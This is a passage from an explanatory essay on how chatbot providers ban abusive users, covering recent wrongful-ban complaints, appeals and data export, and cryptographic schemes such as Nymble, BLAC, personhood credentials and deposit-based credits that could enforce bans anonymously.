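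By then his case had attracted wide attention. On 26 October, after the programmer Eric Raymond criticised AI companies' security policies, an OpenAI researcher replied publicly that such blocks were mostly accidental, because research is hard to distinguish from an attack. He added that the company had never forbidden reverse engineering and was fixing the problem.

Less prominent users describe a harder time. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for computer security jobs attributed their ban to pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. OpenAI upheld the ban and said it would consider no further appeals. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, another user reported that OpenAI had withdrawn one warning after an appeal but upheld a second. Outsiders can't check these stories, and OpenAI may know of conduct that the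 users left out.

A much larger set of complaints appeared on 7 and 8 November, when users on Reddit, OpenAI's developer forum and Chinese forums reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. Some were paying $200 a month, and some lost access to chats and work built up over a long time, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

Many of the reported closures involved shared subscriptions, resold credits or accounts bought at low regional prices. But 机器之心 also found complaints from people who said they had used their accounts only for themselves, in some cases just to read academic papers with the free version. OpenAI told one Pro subscriber that it suspected their account was linked to one it had closed earlier. The subscriber denied having or using another account and appealed, but OpenAI upheld the ban about an hour later, 凤凰网科技 reported.

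Users suggested that OpenAI was acting against resale and distillation, enforcing its new limits on cards and devices, or preparing for the usage policies due on 20 November. Less plausibly, some blamed a manager who had just joined from Anthropic. 第一财经 said an automated system closed the accounts without individual human review, but named no source.

OpenAI's support account replied on the developer forum that it couldn't handle appeals there because they involved private account information. It directed people to the appeal link in their ban email, or to a form if they had received no email. It didn't explain the closures or say how many accounts were affected. In September, however, OpenAI had reported disrupting a large distillation campaign. That makes the first explanation more plausible for the shared and resold accounts, but it doesn't show why any particular user lost access.

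Wrongful bans also make rightful ones less of a deterrent. If a rule-breaker has a probability *p* of being banned and a rule-follower has a probability *r*, breaking the rules raises the risk by only *p* − *r*, so a ban deters when (*p* − *r*)*L* > *G*. If Ruth has a 3% chance of losing her $502 account for breaking the rules, her expected loss is about $15, which outweighs a $10 gain. But if honest users faced a 1.5% chance of a wrongful ban, breaking the rules would add only about $7.50 to her expected loss, too little to deter her.

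### Appeals and saved chats

Banned users lose less if they win an appeal or get a copy of their data. Claude users must log in with the banned account to open the appeal form. On the same screen, people with personal accounts can export their chats or delete the account without contacting the company. Anthropic lets every banned user delete their account, but it may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

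ChatGPT users are in a weaker position. They can normally request a data export in their settings, but OpenAI warns that this isn't available to people who are logged out. They can also request their data through OpenAI's privacy portal, though OpenAI doesn't specify in its help centre whether this works for a closed account, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026). People in the European Union and the United Kingdom keep their legal right to a copy of their personal data after their account is closed.

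The same article quotes a subscriber of about four years who received one refusal within minutes of appealing and another after about a minute. "That's too fast for anyone to have read it," the subscriber wrote. Fast refusals suggest automation but don't prove that the bans were wrong, since a person may have reviewed the account before OpenAI closed it. Even a successful appeal may not restore everything. After an earlier series of closures in June, one user received an apology and regained their account, but it was on the free plan.

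Letting people take their chats with them makes a ban slightly easier to bear. If Ruth could export the $250 worth of chats and notes in her five-year account, a ban would cost her $252, and OpenAI would need a 4% chance of catching her to deter her, instead of 2%. But withholding chats would also do more harm to people banned by mistake, who might lose a diary they had kept in ChatGPT.

### A ban compared with dismissal

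An employee who sends threats from work could lose their job. If they earn £30,000 a year and take three months to find another, they lose £7,500 before tax. Ruth, by contrast, paid nothing for the Frank account and may be able to replace it tonight.

A dismissed employee may also have to explain the dismissal to the next employer. British banks, for example, must get references covering the previous six years before filling many regulated roles. OpenAI doesn't ask new users for a reference from Anthropic, and Ruth hasn't given either company a name that would help it find her record with the other.

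Neither a dismissal nor a ban creates a criminal record, but some dismissals have legal consequences. In England, an employer that dismisses a care worker for harming a patient must report the worker to a public body that can bar them from similar work. Nobody keeps a register of barred chatbot users. Prosecution would be a far more serious threat to Ruth than a ban, but the police would first have to trace the account to her.

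A ban can hurt someone who relies on a chatbot for their living. 机器之心 notes that people banned in November could lose half-finished projects and material they owed clients. 第一财经 reports that earlier in the year Anthropic cut off a company with three million users overnight, and separately closed more than 60 paid accounts at once, without a detailed explanation. A banned user usually has to start by asking the company that imposed the ban to reverse it, whereas many employees can challenge an unfair dismissal before a tribunal.

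### What bans can still do

Bans can be useful even when they don't deter anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts from Russia that had promoted a supposed research institute based in Israel. The investigation started with AI-written social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and an index that praised Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the operation, so people who came across the institute elsewhere could learn who was behind it. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so it is hard to tell how much harm the ban prevented.

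Bans can also slow an organisation down, though sometimes not by much. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used to copy Claude, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. It can demand identity checks from accounts that show signs of resale, so an operator may need another person or a convincing fake for each account. But Anthropic warned investors that some banned customers might still return through replacement accounts.

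For an ordinary user, a ban may be the first sign that anyone has noticed what they are doing. Anthropic warns some users before it bans them, which gives those who misunderstood the rules a chance to stop. If OpenAI closed the Frank account while Ruth was still writing her threats, she would lose the draft and might decide not to send it. A ban protects much less against someone determined to continue, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with her second account.

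## Enforcing bans without knowing names

To enforce a ban, OpenAI has to recognise the banned user when they come back, but it doesn't have to know their name. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, digital proofs that people store on their own devices. People can use them to show that they have a right to use a service without revealing who they are.

A credential that supports bans has to meet three conditions. Each person can get only one, since someone with a spare could ignore a ban. Nobody can link its uses to each other or to a name. The provider can still block the holder after abuse. The last two conditions seem to conflict, because a provider that can't connect visitors to their earlier sessions can't refuse them for earlier abuse.

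### One tag for each service

The simplest compromise lets a provider link a person's visits to its own service, but not to anyone else's. The person's device holds a secret number, *x*, and turns it into a different tag for each service:

tag = H(service)ˣ

H is a public function that converts the service's name into a number. As with blind signatures, the arithmetic keeps only remainders.

Suppose the device divides by 23, OpenAI's number is 2, Anthropic's is 3 and Ruth's secret is 6. At OpenAI, 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so her tag is 18. At Anthropic, 3⁶ = 729, which leaves 16, so her tag there is 16. If OpenAI bans tag 18, it will see 18 again whenever she tries to register, whatever email address or phone she uses. Her son's secret is 7, so his tag at OpenAI is 13, and he can still sign up on the same laptop.

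These numbers are too small to protect anyone. OpenAI could try every possible secret, or notice that 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, so raising Ruth's OpenAI tag to the power of 8 gives her Anthropic tag. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do either.

Ruth must also be unable to create a new secret after a ban. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes one solution, in which an issuer keeps a list of public keys, one for each person it has approved. Ruth's device then proves to OpenAI that her secret matches some key on the list and that her tag comes from that secret. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that these two claims are true.

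Tags would remove most of the guesswork from recognising banned users, because the provider would only have to look up one number. But the provider could also link everything a user does under the same tag, just as it can with an ordinary pseudonymous account.

### Nymble's one-day bans

Wikipedia's administrators had a similar problem with Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses. They couldn't block individual vandals who used it, so they blocked everyone on it. *Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that would let a website block one Tor user without identifying them.

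Nymble divides the information it needs between two managers. The Pseudonym Manager receives the user's IP address and issues a pseudonym for the day, but doesn't receive the name of the site the user wants to visit. The Nymble Manager receives the pseudonym and the name of the site, but not the IP address. It gives the user a series of tickets for that site, such as 288 tickets, one for each five-minute period of the day.

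The manager makes each ticket from a secret seed and uses two one-way functions, *f* and *g*, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse:

next seed = *f*(current seed)

ticket = *g*(current seed)

Without a seed, a site can't tell that two tickets belong to the same user. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot to write threats at 9:00, and OpenAI complains about the ticket she used at 11:00. The Nymble Manager then gives OpenAI her seed for 11:00, which OpenAI can use to calculate her remaining tickets and refuse them until midnight. OpenAI can't calculate her earlier tickets from the seed, so her earlier visits remain unlinkable, including any she made between 9:00 and 11:00. Before presenting a ticket, Ruth's software checks the site's blocklist and disconnects if she is on it.

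Checking a ticket takes the site about a millisecond. The site has to complain on the same day, so a reviewer who read Ruth's request the next morning would be too late. Bans are deliberately short because internet providers reassign IP addresses. Nymble could use a more reliable identifier than IP addresses, such as identity certificates. Tsang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of one person posing as many.

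### BLAC's blocklist of tickets

Nymble's users have to trust that the two managers won't compare records. Tsang, Au and colleagues removed that need with BLAC, a system described in *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007). An issuer gives each person one credential and can't trace how they use it.

BLAC uses almost the same formula as the per-service tag, but adds a new random string, *s*, at every visit:

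ticket = H(*s*, service)ˣ

On one visit, Ruth's string might produce the number 2 and the ticket 18. On the next, it might produce 3 and 16. OpenAI can't tell that the tickets came from one person. If it later decides that the first visit was abusive, it adds that visit's string and ticket to its blocklist. Everyone who wants to enter must then prove that their secret doesn't produce 18 from 2, without revealing the secret. Ruth can't prove this, but her son can, because his secret produces 13 from 2.

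OpenAI learns only that someone on the list tried to enter. It can add a ticket to the list long after the visit, for any reason, and remove the ticket to lift the ban. The 2010 version of the system, described in *BLAC* by Tsang, Au and colleagues, also lets a service wait for a chosen number of offences before blocking someone, although their test software blocked people after one.

Logging in takes more time and data as the list grows, because a visitor has to prove something about every entry. On a desktop computer of the time, logging in took 0.06 seconds with an empty list and 1.19 seconds with 400 entries. Each entry added about 0.27 kilobytes of data. With an entry for each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, each login would transfer about 3 gigabytes and take nine hours on the same computer.

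Issuing one credential per person would shorten the ban list, since resellers ran many of the banned accounts. But even if each banned person accounted for a hundred bans on average, a login would still take over five minutes and transfer 31 megabytes. PEREA, a faster successor, works only if the service detects abuse before the user logs in a set number of times after it.

Services could also share a blocklist if they left the service's name out of the formula. Anthropic could then refuse someone OpenAI had banned. But if Anthropic's list held only OpenAI's tickets, Anthropic would learn from each refusal that the visitor had used ChatGPT.

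BLAC can support a ban but not a prosecution. If Ruth's former partner went to the police, neither OpenAI nor the issuer could identify her from her tickets. Some other anonymous credentials give an official the power to unmask users, which resembles the traceable anonymity that Solove favours. Tsang and colleagues object that users could never be sure the official would use this power fairly.

### Tokens that run out

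A provider can limit abuse without a blocklist by giving each person a fixed allowance of anonymous tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a group of standards for such tokens, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. They separate three roles: the attester checks the user or device, the issuer signs the token, and the website accepts it. For example, Apple might vouch that a request comes from a genuine iPhone without the website learning whose iPhone it is.

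*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2025), a draft from the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, adds a balance to anonymous tokens. A user could receive 100 credits, spend three on a long answer and get a new token for the other 97. The issuer can't link the purchase of credits to their use, or one use to another.

Such a token limits how much a person can do, but contains nothing that a provider could use to recognise them later. A provider might be able to punish abuse by withholding the unspent credit. Tsang and colleagues discuss a similar design from 1997, in which a service blocks a user by refusing to renew their token at the end of a visit. They rejected it for Wikipedia because moderators usually find vandalism after the vandal has left. It may suit chatbots better, because an automatic filter can judge a prompt before the answer is finished.

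The punishment would be mild. Ruth would lose 97 credits, as would anyone the filter wrongly flagged. They could return when the next allowance arrived, unless the attester knew to refuse them.

### Personhood credentials

All these designs depend on someone to ensure that each person gets only one credential. Adler and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, propose personhood credentials for this purpose. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder can create a separate tag for each service. Even if the issuer and the services pooled their records, they couldn't use the credential to trace its holder.

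Governments, charities or companies could issue the credentials, and could check for duplicates in several ways.

| Check | How it finds duplicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The issuer records that someone has used the document | Some people have none, and criminals forge or borrow them |
| Body scan, such as an iris or fingerprint | The issuer compares the scan with earlier ones | The issuer has to handle sensitive data, and the scanner may be insecure |
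| Vouching | People who already hold credentials confirm that the applicant is real | Different groups of friends may vouch for the same person twice |

An issuer that checks passports only needs to know whether someone has already used a given passport. It doesn't have to record which credential went to which holder.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that people who distrust one can choose another, but this weakens bans. If OpenAI accepted three issuers and Ruth qualified with all of them, she could return twice after her first ban. They argue that giving a user three chances is far better than giving 100, and suggest accepting issuers whose memberships can't easily overlap, such as two states that each require residence.

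The paper also warns that people without a credential might lose access to important services, and that older people might struggle with repeated checks. Some people might censor themselves because they don't believe the promise of anonymity. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, and a dishonest service could pretend that a credential needed renewing in order to collect users' identity documents. Large services would also find it easier to enforce bad rules, since banned people couldn't open another account.

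Existing systems have far fewer users than ChatGPT. The largest that Adler and colleagues mention is Worldcoin, which scans irises and reported six million sign-ups in July 2024. Sam Altman co-founded the company that developed it. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. The government of British Columbia issues a similar credential to residents.

### Deposits that a user can lose

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin of the Ethereum cryptocurrency project, replaces the proof of personhood with money. A user pays a deposit into a program on a blockchain, then sends prompts with zero-knowledge proofs that the deposit covers them. The rule for request number *i*, counting from zero, is

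(*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*

where *C* is the most a request can cost, *D* is the deposit and *R* is the total of the refunds so far. A $100 deposit covers 500 requests at a maximum of 20 cents. If each really costs 5 cents, the provider refunds $75, enough for another 375.

Each request uses a numbered ticket, and anyone who uses a ticket twice can lose their deposit. The user's secret key, *k*, and the ticket number determine a straight line, *y* = *k* + *ax*. Each message fixes a value of *x*, and the user must reveal the matching *y*. Suppose *k* is 5 and *a* is 3. One message might reveal the point (2, 11), which lies on countless lines. If the user uses the same ticket for another message and reveals (4, 17), anyone can draw the line through both points, find that *k* is 5, and use the key to claim the deposit.

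A version of this technique is already in use on a blockchain network, which Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups*.

Asking for help with threats doesn't break any mathematical rule, so Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit for abuse. The provider can have this deposit destroyed if a prompt violates its policies. Because it can't keep the money, it has no financial reason to invent violations. It has to record each penalty publicly, so outsiders can see how often it imposes them.

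This could deter Ruth where a ban on a free account would not. If the threats are worth $10 to her, the second deposit is $50 and the provider catches half of such requests, her expected loss of $25 exceeds what she gains. But she could return by paying another deposit, so the penalty works more like a fine than a ban.

The proposal does not explain how the blockchain program would identify the right deposit to destroy. The provider identifies the offending request by a code that nobody is supposed to be able to link to a deposit. A proof like BLAC's, in which users show that none of their past requests is on a list of violations, might solve this problem.

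A former machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out another problem in a reply to the proposal: a provider could group requests by the length and timing of the answers, even if the payments were unlinkable. He suggested charging for a few fixed sizes of request, which would make requests look more alike but add an estimated 20 to 40% to the cost. He also showed that a revised version of the proposal let the provider link a user's payments through their encrypted balance, and the authors changed it. Developers have built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but without the rate limits and penalties.

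### How the designs fail

The table compares how four of the designs handle common problems. Some entries are inferences, because the proposals don't cover every case.

| Problem | Personhood credential | Nymble | BLAC | Zero-knowledge credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user loses the credential | A replacement may have a new tag, which escapes old bans | The same connection gets the same pseudonym that day | The service can link the replacement's uses for a while | The user probably loses the deposit |
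| Someone rents out a credential or hands it over under threat | The ban falls on the original holder | The ban falls on the connection's owner | The ban falls on the original holder | The original holder may lose the deposit |
| The issuer is corrupt | It can invent people or reject real ones | Either manager can undo bans or frame users, and both together can trace them | It can invent people, but can't trace or frame users | No issuer, but the provider can destroy deposits unfairly |
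| The user has no identity document | A body scan or vouching may be enough | No document needed | Depends on the issuer | No document needed, but the user must have money |
| The provider bans someone by mistake | The person may have no other way in | The ban ends within a day | The provider can remove the ticket | Nobody can restore the destroyed deposit |

Replacing lost credentials is difficult because an issuer that keeps no link between a person and their credential can't cancel the old one. If it issues a new one anyway, banned users can evade their bans by claiming to have lost their credentials. Tsang and colleagues suggest that BLAC users who lose a credential should first get a linkable one, and wait longer for an anonymous one each time they lose another. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials should expire quickly, but if each renewal came with a new secret, a ban would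 last only until the banned credential expired.

Renting is harder to prevent. A heavy ChatGPT user would want a lot of money before risking their only credential, but someone who never uses ChatGPT would lose little by renting theirs to Ruth. Intermediaries in the Claude market already recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks, and could also recruit them to obtain credentials.

Allowing several accounts per credential would help these intermediaries. The Tor network once allowed two relays, the servers that carry its traffic, at each IP address, and later raised the limit to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that the increase made one kind of attack on the network 8 to 72% cheaper, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay.

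A person banned by mistake could appeal anonymously under BLAC. Suppose OpenAI blocked a security researcher for taking apart the software in his own television. He could find his ticket on the blocklist and prove it was his without giving his name. OpenAI could then reread the conversation linked to that ticket and remove the ticket, without learning which other conversations were his.

### The ghost trilemma

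No improvement in cryptography will fix all these problems, because someone still has to check facts about people in the physical world. According to the "ghost trilemma" proposed by Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), a system without any trusted authority can't simultaneously verify that a user is a real human, is where they claim to be, and isn't sharing or faking credentials.

They consider each of these properties possible to verify alone, but combining them is harder. A computer can estimate a device's location by timing its replies to within thousandths of a second, but a person takes seconds to answer a question that only a human could answer. The device might therefore be in Hull while the person answering is in Moscow. A system can confirm that someone is both human and unique, but that person can sell the credential a minute later.

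Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the trilemma holds because the participants would have to agree on the results of the checks, although some may lie. They rely on a known proof that no method can guarantee such agreement in a limited time. That proof doesn't rule out methods that almost always succeed, and Mukherjee and colleagues call their argument incomplete and treat the trilemma as a rule of thumb.

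The trilemma matters to Anthropic, which wants to keep out both banned people and users in China. A personhood credential could help enforce the bans, but its tag wouldn't show where Ruth was, so Anthropic would have to trust someone else to check her location.

Mukherjee and colleagues sketch a system that uses chain shops as the trusted authority. A person receives a code by post and takes it to a branch, where an employee checks their identity and address and takes a fingerprint or marks their skin with long-lasting ink. The system also limits how many people can verify from one address, which could exclude people in large households.

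Even this wouldn't stop someone from selling or surrendering a credential after leaving the shop. Mukherjee and colleagues see no technical fix for this. Some online voting systems use a partial defence: they give people fake credentials that only they can tell from the real one, so they can hand over a fake under threat. This doesn't stop anyone from willingly selling the real one.

### No large chatbot provider does this yet

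As of early December 2026, no large chatbot provider has announced that it uses any of these schemes to enforce bans. Brave's subscription tokens and Apple's single-use credentials use related cryptography to hide who is asking, but they don't let anyone ban a person for a harmful prompt. OpenAI employees helped write the August 2024 personhood paper, but the company asked for government documents when it began verifying developers in April 2025.

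One participant in the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits* didn't expect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to adopt such a system soon, and hoped smaller, privacy-focused services would start. Another argued that OpenAI couldn't adopt it, because rules require some businesses to identify their customers.

Providers also have commercial reasons to keep ordinary accounts, which let them save chats, take card payments and personalise answers. A provider could offer an anonymous credential as an alternative to a passport check and keep email sign-up for everyone else. Ruth would then have no reason to get a credential, because she could open another free account with a new email address.
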